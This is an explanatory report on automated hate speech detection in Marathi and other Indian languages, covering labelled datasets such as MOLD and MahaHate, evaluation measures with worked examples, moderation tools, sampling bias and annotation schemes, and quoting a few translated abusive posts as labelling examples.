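# Automated hate speech detection in Marathi and other low-resource Indian languages

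## The task, the languages and the measures

Automated hate speech detection is the use of computer programs to find abusive posts on social media. These programs, called classifiers, take the text of a post and assign it a label, such as hateful, offensive or acceptable, usually with a confidence score. Most research concerns English. Marathi, the main language of the western Indian state of Maharashtra, has more than 80 million speakers, but researchers released the first labelled collection of offensive Marathi posts only in 2021.

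Hate speech here means abuse aimed at a group, or at a person as a member of that group. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2021) gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example. Offensive language is the wider category of insults, threats and swearing, whoever the target is. Calling one politician a fool is offensive, but it becomes hate speech when the insult is aimed at everyone of that politician's caste. The exact boundary varies somewhat from dataset to dataset.

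Commercial tools return more than a single label. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack, among others. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. Its hate category covers caste as well as race, religion and gender, while abuse of unprotected groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Whoever runs the tool decides how high a score must be before a post is hidden or sent to a human moderator.

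The obvious users of automated hate speech detection are social networks and news sites with comment sections, but Indian police forces use it too. In Maharashtra, the Nagpur police run a monitoring tool called Garuda Drishti. By June 2025, 30,108 accounts had been reviewed and 643 objectionable posts flagged, according to Fartode's *Garuda Drushti* (2025). Two months later, The Week's *Maharashtra has access to world's best tech to curb cyber crime* (2025) quoted the state's chief minister as saying that the tool had examined 30,000 posts and that 650 had been removed. Because one source counts accounts reviewed and the other counts posts, these figures give no reliable rate of flagging. The Hyderabad police launched a similar system, SOCEYE, to find hateful and communally sensitive posts, according to OECD's *Hyderabad Police Deploy AI Tool SOCEYE for Harmful Content Detection* (2026).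 DW describes a tool for people who receive abuse, Uli, which the Indian group Tattle began so that users could filter abuse themselves. The same article cites a study by IT for Change that found 30,460 hateful comments directed at women in eight days of 2020, in eight languages including Marathi.

### Marathi and its labelled data

A low-resource language is one with few labelled datasets and language tools, however many people speak it. *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a comparative study of four languages, applies the term to Tamil because training data is scarce. The Marathi dataset that Gaikwad, Ranasinghe and colleagues released in *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Identification for Low Resource Languages* (2021) had 2,499 labelled tweets. One English dataset they used for comparison had 14,100, and another had over nine million, though other models had labelled those. More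 data would not necessarily solve the problem. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that moderation in languages such as Tamil and Swahili also suffers from structural inequities, including the habit of designing models around English.

Marathi and Hindi are both Indo-Aryan languages written in the Devanagari script. They share much vocabulary, and many Marathi speakers know Hindi. Labelled Hindi text can therefore partly make up for a shortage of labelled Marathi text, but it can also mislead a classifier. Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025), in *UNITYAI-GUARD*, train a separate classifier for each of seven Indian languages because a word that is neutral in one may be an insult in another. For example, they say South Indian users may take certain North Indian surnames for abuse.

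Many people type Marathi in Latin letters on social media, with no fixed spelling. The word आहे ("is") may appear as *ahe* or *aahe*, and नाही ("no" or "not") as *nahi*, *naahi* or *nhi*. A program that compares whole words treats each spelling as a different word. Writers also code-mix, using words from two or more languages in one post, most often Marathi with English or Hindi. Training data that contains only standard Marathi in Devanagari therefore represents just part of what Marathi speakers write.

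Three datasets recur in the research. The Marathi Offensive Language Dataset (MOLD), compiled by Gaikwad and colleagues, contains 2,499 tweets, each labelled offensive or not offensive. Velankar and colleagues published MahaHate, a larger set of Marathi tweets, in 2022. *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026), a survey of language resources for India, includes MahaHate as the Marathi entry among its hate speech datasets. MeHate, from 2023, consists of posts that mix Marathi and English.

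Much of the early work on these languages came out of HASOC (Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification), a competition that began in 2019 at an Indian research conference, the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation. The organisers give teams labelled posts for training, then rank their predictions on a separate test set. Marathi joined English and Hindi in 2021, with MOLD as its data, and 65 teams submitted 652 sets of predictions across the three languages. For English and Hindi, Mandl and colleagues also set a finer task that separated hate speech, insults to individuals and plain swearing. For Marathi, they set only the coarse task, which put all three in one class. The best Marathi result that year, a macro-F1 score (explained below) of 0.91, therefore measures how well the system found offensive language in general, not how well it found hate speech.

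### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Most recent classifiers start from a pre-trained language model. The best-known example, BERT, is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. Training gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions, which gives the network a serviceable representation of how words are used in context. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer that converts this representation into a probability for each class, then continue training on posts that people have labelled. Because pre-training has already captured much of how the language is used, a few thousand labelled posts can be enough to produce a usable classifier.

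An experiment by Beniwal and colleagues shows how much fine-tuning, the second stage, contributes. They tested multilingual BERT on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral Marathi texts. Without fine-tuning, it classified 51% of them correctly, about the same as chance, because learning to guess hidden words doesn't teach a network which posts people call toxic. After fine-tuning on about 38,000 labelled Marathi texts, it classified 85% correctly.

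### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Accuracy, the share of posts that a classifier labels correctly, is the most intuitive score and often a poor one, because hateful posts are usually a small minority. The usual alternatives start from four counts. For the hateful class, true positives (TP) are hateful posts that the classifier flags and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are acceptable posts that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are acceptable posts that it leaves alone. Then:

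precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = the sum of the F1 scores of all classes / the number of classes

A tool with low precision is often wrong when it flags a post as hateful, and one with low recall misses many hateful posts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Lowering the score at which a tool flags a post generally raises recall but reduces precision.

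Take an invented test set of 1,000 posts, 50 of them hateful, and a timid classifier that flags ten:

| | Flagged as hateful | Passed as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (50) | 5 | 45 |
| Acceptable (950) | 5 | 945 |

The classifier's accuracy is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, but it misses nine in ten hateful posts. For the hateful class, precision is 5/10 = 0.50, recall is 5/50 = 0.10, and F1 is 0.17. For the acceptable class, F1 is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.57, which is not far above the 0.49 that a program would get by labelling every post acceptable. Some papers also report weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. Here it would be 0.93, which again makes the failure hard to see.

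The baseline score depends on the mix of classes. MOLD's test set has 418 tweets that are not offensive and 207 that are, so a program that never flags anything gets 67% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.40. That 0.40 is the baseline for judging the HASOC winner's 0.91. Real streams are far more imbalanced than any of these test sets. Meta (2022) put hate speech at 0.02% of what people see on Facebook, and at that prevalence a program that never flags anything would be 99.98% accurate.

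A classifier can also fail by flagging too much. The untuned multilingual BERT in the experiment above caught 96% of the toxic Marathi texts, but its precision was only 51%. Its F1 for the toxic class was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every text, since half the test set was toxic. The same figures imply a macro-F1 of about 0.39. An F1 score means little unless the paper states which class it refers to or how it was averaged.

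All these scores treat the human labels as correct. To check how consistent the labels are, researchers have two people label the same posts and compute Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose that two annotators each mark 35% of posts as offensive, roughly the proportion in MOLD. They would agree by chance on 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 of the posts. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.545) / 0.455, or 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance level. Gaikwad and colleagues had three pairs of annotators label the same 100 tweets and obtained kappas of 0.91, 0.79 and 0.77. Raw percentages are harder to interpret. At the same 35% rate, 72% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.38.

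### Which Indian languages general tools cover

Someone who wants to moderate Marathi posts without building a classifier has a few general tools to choose from. One of the best known, Perspective API, is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, but it doesn't support Marathi. Beniwal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the only Indian languages it covered were Hindi and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English, and Perspective API's own list of 18 languages confirms this. Marathi will not be added, because the last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and is offering no direct help with migration.

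Microsoft trained and tested its hate filter on eight languages, none of them Indian. Microsoft says the filter can work in many others, though its accuracy may vary. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024 to screen conversations with chatbots, officially supports Hindi but no other Indian language. Large language models can also classify posts from a written instruction alone, even in languages their makers don't advertise.

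OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) compares the company's new moderation model with the old one in 40 languages. It reports some of the largest gains for Indian languages: 6.4-fold for Telugu, 5.6-fold for Bengali and 4.6-fold for Marathi. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible flagging thresholds and has a maximum of 1. A 4.6-fold gain therefore means that the old model scored below 0.22 on Marathi, but the new model could be anywhere from poor to excellent. OpenAI's developer information from June 2026 gives 0.79 for the hate category, with no breakdown by language.

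Only one of the tools covered here has published scores for Marathi, and it is academic. Beniwal and colleagues put their classifiers online with a public interface for Marathi, Hindi, Telugu, Urdu, Punjabi, Gujarati and Tamil. Their best Marathi models reached an F1 of 0.89 for toxic text, a much broader category than hate speech because the annotators used Llama Guard's list of harms.

Large platforms build their own systems, and Meta has disclosed more about its human reviewers for Marathi than about its detection software. In 2021 the company's head of global policy management told Alawadhi, of *Business Standard*, that Meta had automatic hate speech classifiers in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. Meta's 2022 statement included Marathi among 20 Indian languages with human reviewers, but for detection technology it named only Hindi and Bengali, as examples. Meta's *Transforming content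 enforcement with AI* (2026) then announced systems for "languages spoken by 98% of people online", up from about 80 languages. Marathi is very probably among them because it has so many speakers, but Meta published neither a list nor accuracy figures by language. Meta also may not search every covered language for hate speech, since it describes its proactive enforcement as focused on illegal and the most severe content, and its examples are terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams (Meta, 2026).

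## Collecting posts to label

Very few posts are hateful, so labelling a random sample, the simplest way to build a training set, yields few hateful examples. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labelled random tweets from September 21, 2022: 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. India had the highest share, 1.7%, while the 20,000 tweets from Kenya included 31 hateful ones. These figures include abuse of political groups. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) applied Twitter's own policy, which covers traits such as race, religion and gender, to tweets from the same day, and the average fell to 0.29%.

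Neither study covers Marathi, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the work involved. MahaHate contains 6,250 tweets labelled as hate. At the Indian rate of 1.7%, a team would have to label about 368,000 random tweets to find that many. Tweets used to be plentiful. *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016) drew on a 1% random stream that supplied 1.6 billion of them in a year. Labelling is the bottleneck. In the 2026 study, three people read each of 45,000 English tweets to find 114 hateful ones.

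Most teams therefore collect posts from places where they expect to find abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six frequently cited datasets and found that none was a pure random sample. Some teams had supplemented a random sample with posts more likely to be abusive, such as those by users blocked for personal attacks. Others had searched for topics or words that tend to attract abuse. MeHate uses a random sample of mixed Marathi-English posts, but MOLD and MahaHate both rely on searches.

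### MOLD: 22 curse words

Gaikwad and colleagues searched Twitter for 22 common Marathi curse words to find offensive tweets, and for the hashtag #Marathi and phrases about politics, entertainment and sports to find harmless ones. Six volunteers then labelled the 2,547 results, so the labels reflect readers' judgement rather than which search found each tweet. The volunteers could reject tweets with four or more non-Marathi words.

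Gaikwad and colleagues wanted roughly the same proportion of offensive tweets as in OLID, an English dataset that is one-third offensive, and ended up with 35%. Because this proportion was a design choice, it doesn't measure how common abuse is on Marathi Twitter.

The main bias comes from the word list. People can be abusive without using a curse word, through stereotypes, sarcasm or jokes, and MOLD could include such tweets only if the other searches happened to find them. A classifier trained on MOLD therefore gets many examples of swearing and probably few of insinuation. Zampieri, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2022) later extended the dataset to 3,611 tweets and gathered another 8,000 for a companion set labelled with the help of models. They used the same collection method for both, so the larger sets have the same bias.

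### MahaHate: abusive words and public figures

Velankar, Patil and colleagues (2022) used a much longer list for *L3Cube-MahaHate*, with over 150 abusive words in Devanagari. They searched for each word with Twint, a free scraping tool, and covered about five years of tweets from the Maharashtra region. They kept fewer than 150 tweets per query so that no single word would dominate. The cap works, but it also hides how often people use each insult, because a rare insult can supply as many tweets as a common one.

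They collected over 40,000 tweets in all and labelled about 28,000 as hate, offensive, profane or "not" (none of these). They discarded more than 3,000 as noisy, including some with regional words, and kept 6,250 in each class.

Velankar and colleagues collected the "not" tweets from a different source. They picked some Marathi personalities and scraped their tweets, reasoning that this would avoid bias towards any word. This method avoids search words but introduces a source bias. Public figures post greetings, thanks and announcements, and in one of the paper's examples of a harmless tweet, the writer thanks followers for their love and blessings. The abusive tweets came from anyone who had used a listed word. The two groups therefore differ in author, style and subject as well as in abusiveness.

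Velankar and colleagues also left out any reference to the author of each tweet. This doesn't eliminate author bias, although they argued that it did, because a classifier can learn an author's favourite topics and phrases from the text alone.

### How a model learns the wrong thing

Imagine an extreme version of such a dataset, in which every hateful tweet contains a listed word and every acceptable tweet comes from a handful of politicians and actors. Training favours whatever separates the classes, and two crude rules would separate them perfectly. One flags any post with a listed word. The other passes any post that sounds like a public figure and flags the rest. This is how both would treat four invented posts:

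| Post, in translation | Listed-word rule | Public-figure rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm wishes to all on Ganesh Chaturthi!" | Pass | Pass | Acceptable |
| "You [listed insult], your whole caste are thieves" | Flag | Flag | Hateful |
| "Warm wishes on Maharashtra Day! Let us rid our state of these migrants" | Pass | Pass | Hateful |
| "A man on the bus called me a [listed insult]" | Flag | Flag | Acceptable |

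Both rules label the first two posts correctly, because those resemble the training data, and mislabel the last two. A test set collected in the same way would contain almost nothing like the last two, so the model would seem to perform very well. MahaHate has this problem to a lesser degree, since people read and labelled the tweets. But its annotators marked any tweet with a swear word as profane, even if it was also hateful, so the listed-word rule predicts that class very well.

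A popular English dataset shows both problems. It has many tweets about women as football commentators, a subject that had attracted sexist remarks. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, when at most 5% were. Removing the 17 search words from the original dataset lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.80 to 0.76. The dataset also had a strong author bias. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written over 70% of the sexist ones, so a model could score well on racism by recognising one person's tweets.

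Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author. Where a harmless word has become a sign of abuse in the dataset, they also suggest adding random posts that contain it, since most of these will be harmless. For MahaHate, the equivalent would be to add harmless tweets by ordinary users, especially complaints and arguments.

*Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) describes a partial solution to the author problem. The harmless half of its dataset included about 20,000 tweets by politicians from all elected parties, who were likely to discuss the same subjects without abuse. It also included 30,000 tweets, each from a different user, so a classifier could not learn any one user's style from them. The hateful half, however, came from only about a hundred accounts.

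Harmless posts can be unrepresentative even when nobody chose whose posts to collect. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that the harmless comments in a well-known Wikipedia dataset are disproportionately about topics specific to Wikipedia.

The choice of platform may matter more than the sampling method. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) compared boosted random sampling with topic sampling on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. Topic sampling lowered the F1 for abuse by 14 points on Wikipedia and by 5 on Civil Comments. The difference between platforms was larger. With boosted random sampling, F1 was 66 on Wikipedia and 34 on Civil Comments. MOLD, MahaHate and HASOC 2021 consist entirely of tweets, so even perfect sampling of tweets might not prepare a classifier for YouTube comments.

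### HASOC 2021: a deliberately weak filter

Mandl and colleagues collected new tweets for the Hindi and English parts of HASOC 2021, starting with topics that were trending at the time, mainly India's second Covid wave and the violence after the West Bengal election. The hashtags included #ResignModi, #BengalBurning and #chinesevirus.

They then trained a support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, on the HASOC data from 2019 and 2020. They deliberately kept it weak, with an F1 of about 0.5. They took a random selection of the tweets it flagged, then added a random 5% of those it had not flagged and some tweets found by searching for profane words. At least two people labelled each tweet.

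A weak classifier is useful for choosing which tweets to label because a strong one would mostly return the kinds of abuse that the earlier datasets already contained. A weak one also flags more harmless tweets by mistake, and these are worth labeling because they look abusive. In the resulting training sets, 31% of the Hindi tweets and 65% of the English tweets were offensive.

Although the filter is weak, it still skews the sample towards tweets that resemble the abuse of 2019 and 2020, so new slurs and veiled attacks had to come in mainly through the unflagged 5%. The hashtags add a topic bias. A model trained on these tweets could treat the words "Modi" or "China" as signs of abuse, just as the English classifier did with football. Its training data would also cover the arguments of spring 2021 much better than later ones.

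### What forced balance does

Velankar and colleagues chose four equal classes because they make models easier to build, and acknowledge that these do not reflect the true distribution. This is reasonable for training, since a model can otherwise score well by never predicting the rare class. But three-quarters of MahaHate's tweets are abusive in some way, so a model trained on them will tend to flag too many posts unless someone adjusts its threshold.

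A balanced test set also makes a classifier's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. If a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, 90% of its flags are correct when half the posts are hateful, but only 13% are correct when 1.7% of posts are hateful. A team can avoid this distortion by balancing only the training set and testing on a random sample.

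The mix of abusive posts changes too. In *HateDay*, offensive posts were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language. MahaHate has only two offensive or profane tweets for each hateful one. A model trained on MahaHate learns from relatively few insults that are not hate speech, the kind of post that caused many of the false alarms in *HateDay*.

Search terms also influence which groups appear as targets. MahaHate's hate class is mostly about political parties and the government, whereas 41% of the hate in *HateDay*'s Indian sample concerned religion. The two samples differ in language and period, so the comparison is only suggestive. Across its 12 samples, *HateDay* found that models did better where the targets in existing datasets matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but it found no significant correlation between performance and the amount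 of labelled data. A team with a small budget therefore has good reason to widen its range of sources before collecting more posts from the same ones.

### Getting posts now

MOLD and MahaHate were built when tweets were free to collect. Gaikwad and colleagues used Twitter's API, the interface through which programs request data, and Velankar and colleagues used Twint, which no longer works. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024. In February 2026 X moved most of its remaining free users to a pay-per-use system, with an exception for public utility apps, according to *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (Roboin, 2026).

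For a small project, X's pay-per-use pricing may be cheaper than the flat rates it replaced. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) lists the previous options as $200 and $5,000. In March 2026 the price was $0.005 per post read, according to a vendor's guide, TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026). At that price, MahaHate's 40,000 tweets would cost about $200, and the 368,000 random tweets in the earlier calculation about $1,840. Both collections are well below X's cap of 3 million posts a month for pay-per-use customers. Labelling would probably cost far more. Paying more also wouldn't make a keyword search return a random sample.

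Paid access also makes older datasets harder to reuse. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues released the ID numbers of their 540,000 tweets without the text, in line with X's terms. Fetching the text again would cost about $2,700 at the March price, and some of it could not be recovered, because 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared within five months of posting. They sampled from a full day of tweets, which is archived at GESIS in Germany. The archive should include Marathi tweets, so it could be a source for a random sample, though only of one day in 2022.

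Researchers still have limited official access to social media data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a British taskforce found significant barriers after a year of gathering evidence. EU law lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms, but it may be of little help to a team studying Marathi posts in India. Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, also discusses scraping, which needs clearer legal rules, and data donation, in which people hand over their own platform data. Donated data could include posts that keyword searches miss, but volunteers are not a random sample of users.

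Recent projects have mostly switched platforms or reused old data. *IndRegBias* (2026), a study of prejudice between Indian regions, uses 25,000 comments collected from Reddit and YouTube through their official APIs. *BIDWESH* (2025) uses 3,061 comments from an existing Bangla dataset, which native speakers translated into three regional varieties. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, describes a Hindi and Nepali dataset assembled from four earlier ones. It also lists a 2025 set of 5,240 Arabic and Urdu tweets, so some teams still use X. Reusing data takes less work than collecting new posts and avoids the access problem, but the new dataset keeps the topics, search terms and dates of the old one.

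### What to record

Others can judge a sample only if they know how it came about. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, note that datasets differ in platform, sampling process, collection strategy and labelling scheme, among other things. For the biases described above, a collector should record:

- the platform, the dates, the means of access and the method of identifying the language
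- every search word, hashtag and selected account, with the number of posts each supplied and how many of them the annotators judged hateful
- the source of the harmless posts, if it differs from that of the abusive ones
- an anonymous code for each author, so that others can count posts per author and keep the same person out of both the training and test sets
- the training data and threshold of any classifier used as a filter, and the number of unflagged posts added
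- the number of posts collected, labelled, discarded and kept, with the reasons for discarding them
- the share of each class before any balancing

Velankar and colleagues give most of the counts and promised to publish their word list, but they don't say how many personalities they chose or how many tweets they took from each. Readers therefore can't tell whether the harmless class reflects the habits of a few people or hundreds.

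A collector should also label a small random sample under the same rules and publish it separately. If 1.7% of posts are hateful, 1,000 random posts will contain about 17 hateful ones. That is far too few to train on, but enough to estimate that the true share is roughly between 1% and 3%.

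## Choosing the labels and applying them

A team has to choose and define its labels before anyone applies them to posts. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets of hate speech and other abuse. Of these, 34 had two labels, 24 had several mutually exclusive classes, and 54 arranged their labels in levels, usually starting with a yes-or-no question. Marathi has datasets of all three kinds.

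### Three schemes

MOLD and HASOC 2021 use the simplest scheme, a binary one in which anything hateful, insulting or profane counts as offensive. Mandl and colleagues told annotators not to label wording as offensive if it offends nobody, since it might be youth slang.

MahaHate has four classes, and each tweet gets exactly one:

- Hate: abuse of a specific group because of its religion, race, ethnic origin, gender, location or the like, in a way that stirs up violence
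- Offensive: language that insults, dehumanises or threatens a particular individual
- Profane: swearing and cursing
- Not: none of the above

MOLD 2.0, the extended version of MOLD, labels tweets at three levels taken from the English dataset OLID. At level A, annotators decide whether a tweet is offensive. At level B, they mark each offensive tweet as either a targeted insult or threat, or untargeted (mostly plain swearing). At level C, they label the target as an individual, a group or "other". Of the 3,611 tweets, 1,327 are offensive: 429 are untargeted, 554 target individuals, 208 target groups and 136 target something else. None of the labels is called hate speech, though Gaikwad and colleagues note that targeted insults to groups are often hate speech, while those to individuals are often cyberbullying.

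Here are five published tweets labelled under all three schemes, with lightly edited translations. A dagger marks a label the annotators gave, and the other labels follow from the written definitions.

| Tweet, in translation | Binary | MahaHate | MOLD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government must answer now and think of ordinary people | Not offensive | Not† | Not offensive |
| Who are you talking about? Have you no shame? | Offensive | Offensive† | Targeted, individual |
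| News agencies that spread vicious news should be beaten with shoes | Offensive | Hate† | Targeted, other |
| Stupid, what else? | Offensive† | Unclear | Untargeted† |
| This is a government of thankless sick-heads | Offensive† | Hate or profane | Targeted, group† |

The first two tweets are easy to label. The third is hate in MahaHate, but MOLD 2.0's annotators put a similar attack on artists and the media under "other". The fourth fits none of MahaHate's classes well, because "offensive" requires a particular individual and "profane" requires a swear word. The Marathi original of the fifth contains *haramkhor*, roughly "scoundrel", so the tweet is profane if the annotator considers that a swear word and hate if not.

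### Two consequences of MahaHate's rules

Velankar and colleagues put every tweet with a swear word in the profane class, so the hate class contains only hate speech without swearing. The profane class presumably includes much of the crudest abuse of groups, mixed with threats to individuals and casual cursing. One of the published profane examples uses a vulgar word for "fool" and calls for an end to all reservations, the quotas in education and public jobs for disadvantaged castes and other groups. Because the vulgar word was enough to make the tweet profane, the annotators didn't have to decide whether the tweet attacked those groups.

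A classifier trained on these labels will tend to do the same. Someone who looks only at the hate class to find hate speech will miss posts that combine a group insult with an obscenity. Looking at both classes catches those posts but also brings in all the ordinary swearing.

HASOC 2021 also has a profane class, but its definition is nearly the opposite of MahaHate's. Mandl and colleagues defined profane posts as those with unacceptable language "in the absence of insults and abuse". A MahaHate tweet that calls a man an obscene name and warns of consequences is labelled profane, but it would be offensive under the HASOC definition.

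MahaHate's formal definition of hate doesn't mention political groups, but its annotation rules add political opinion, which helps explain why parties and the government dominate the hate class. One of the published examples accuses unnamed politicians of filling their own pockets and not caring whether the public dies. Many readers would call that an accusation of corruption, perhaps an unfair one, rather than hate speech. A police force or platform that treated this class as hate speech would flag a lot of hostile political comment.

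MahaHate isn't unusual in this. The HASOC definition also covers political opinion. Sharma, Singh and Gupta (2023) told annotators of *TABHATE*, a dataset of 2,020 Hindi tweets, to use the label "community targeted" for attacks on organisations and political parties as well as on religions and communities. MOLD 2.0 doesn't label such tweets as hate, but its group label also doesn't distinguish attacks on a cabinet from attacks on a caste.

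When a news account quoted a hateful comment, MahaHate's annotators labelled the tweet as hate, reasoning that it might indirectly promote violence. This rule may suit a platform that wants to limit the spread of a remark regardless of who repeats it. But it is the wrong rule for measuring who produces hate speech, because it counts the reporter along with the speaker.

### Who labelled the tweets, and how far they agreed

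The Marathi annotators were few and, where their background is known, young and well educated. MOLD's six volunteers were native speakers aged 20 to 25 with bachelor's degrees. For MOLD 2.0, Zampieri and colleagues used three master's students working on the project, two women and a man, and held periodic meetings to check that they were following the guidelines. MahaHate's four native speakers labelled the first 200 tweets together to become more consistent, then split up the rest. When they couldn't tell what a writer had intended, all four voted, though Velankar and colleagues don't say what happened when the vote was two against two.

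Most of MahaHate's labels probably come from one person each. This can be reasonable, because a fixed budget covers twice as many tweets with one annotator as with two. But we can't estimate how many labels a second annotator would have changed, and the paper gives no agreement figure.

In HASOC 2021, a third annotator settled conflicts between the first two. Three postgraduate computer science students labelled every tweet in TABHATE. According to *My Boli* (2023), four annotators fluent in Marathi, Hindi and English labelled MeHate, the mixed Marathi-English dataset.

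| Dataset | Annotators | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOLD | Six, in three pairs | Offensive or not | Kappa 0.91, 0.79 and 0.77 |
| MOLD 2.0 | Three | Three levels | Kappa 0.79 |
| MahaHate | Four | Four classes | Not reported |
| MeHate | Four | Hatefulness and sentiment | Kappa 0.86 |
| HASOC 2021, Hindi | Two or three per tweet | Two classes | 72% |
| HASOC 2021, Hindi | Two or three per tweet | Hate, offensive, profane or none | 68% |
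| TABHATE, Hindi | Three | Individual, community or none | Kappa 0.77 |

The differences between the MOLD pairs are smaller than they look. On 100 shared tweets, a kappa of 0.91 means roughly four disagreements, and a kappa of 0.77 or 0.79 means about ten. With samples this small, each kappa has a margin of error of around 0.1, so the first pair's higher kappa may be due to chance. A shared set of 500 tweets would cut the margin by more than half but would take a few extra days of labelling.

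MOLD 2.0's single figure covers all three levels, so it could hide weak agreement on targets behind strong agreement on what is offensive.

The HASOC figures seem to be plain percentage agreement. Given the class proportions in the Hindi training data, 72% on two classes and 68% on the four finer ones both correspond to a kappa of about 0.35. On this estimate, the HASOC annotators were much less consistent than MOLD's, but finer labels didn't make them less consistent. The drop from 72% to 68% is roughly what one would expect from having more labels to choose from.

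The reason for HASOC's much lower agreement is unclear. Its tweets came from bitter arguments over Covid and an election, while MOLD's came partly from searches for curse words, which are easier to recognise. Agreement depends on the sample as well as on the annotators and definitions, so a high kappa may only mean that the tweets were easy to label.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee correct labels, because annotators with similar backgrounds can make the same mistakes. The papers on MOLD and MahaHate don't report their annotators' caste or religion, though either might well affect whether someone recognises a caste insult. This is typical of the field. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets came with no information about the annotators' demographics.

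### Finer labels, lower scores

Velankar and colleagues trained the same types of model on two-class and four-class versions of MahaHate. The best accuracy was 0.909 with two classes and 0.803 with four. Even the worst two-class accuracy, 0.857, was higher than the best four-class one.

Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the number of classes. Both versions are balanced, so random guessing gets 50% right with two classes but only 25% with four. The best models closed 82% of the gap between random guessing and perfect accuracy with two classes, and 74% with four. Although the comparison isn't exact, because the two-class version has over 12,500 additional harmless tweets, the four-class task is clearly harder.

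In HASOC 2021, the best macro-F1 for Hindi fell from 0.78 on the two-class task to 0.56 on the finer one. One reason is low agreement among the annotators, since a model can't reliably predict labels that people apply inconsistently. Another is that the Hindi training data had only 213 profane tweets, and macro-F1 gives that class the same weight as the others. English had 1,196 profane tweets, and its best score fell less, from 0.83 to 0.66, even though the English annotators agreed on only 55% of the finer labels. This suggests that the lack of examples lowered the Hindi score at least as much as the disagreement did, though the two languages differ in other ways too.

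MOLD 2.0 also has few examples of hate speech. Only 157 of its training tweets attack groups, and these include attacks on governments, so even fewer contain hate speech in the strict sense. The best macro-F1 in the original experiments was 0.85 at level A, 0.74 at level B and 0.65 at level C.

Errors also accumulate across levels, which separate scores for each level don't measure. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2022* (Ranasinghe, North and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that treated MOLD 2.0's three levels as three tasks. In real use, a system has to classify a tweet correctly at all three levels to identify it as an attack on a group. If it recognises 90% of the relevant tweets at each level, and its errors are independent, it correctly identifies 73% of these attacks. One team, hate-busters, avoided classifying level by level by predicting all five possible label combinations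 at once, and came first at level B but fourth at level C.

### Recording targets, reasons and disagreement

Newer Indian datasets often record more than a class, and some name the group under attack. Kumar and colleagues list a 2025 Hindi dataset on caste hate, the first of its kind, which experts labelled with help from a language model. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) introduces 5,000 Bangla posts sorted into 21 identity categories, including "Female", "Hindu" and "Artist". These labels let a team check whether a classifier misses abuse of one group more than another. The "hate" label in MahaHate and the "group" label in MOLD 2.0 are too general for this check.

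The categories have to fit the country. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* describes a scheme for English, Urdu and Sindhi with five categories: disability, gender, nationality, race and religion. An Indian team would need to add caste and, in Maharashtra, probably region and language.

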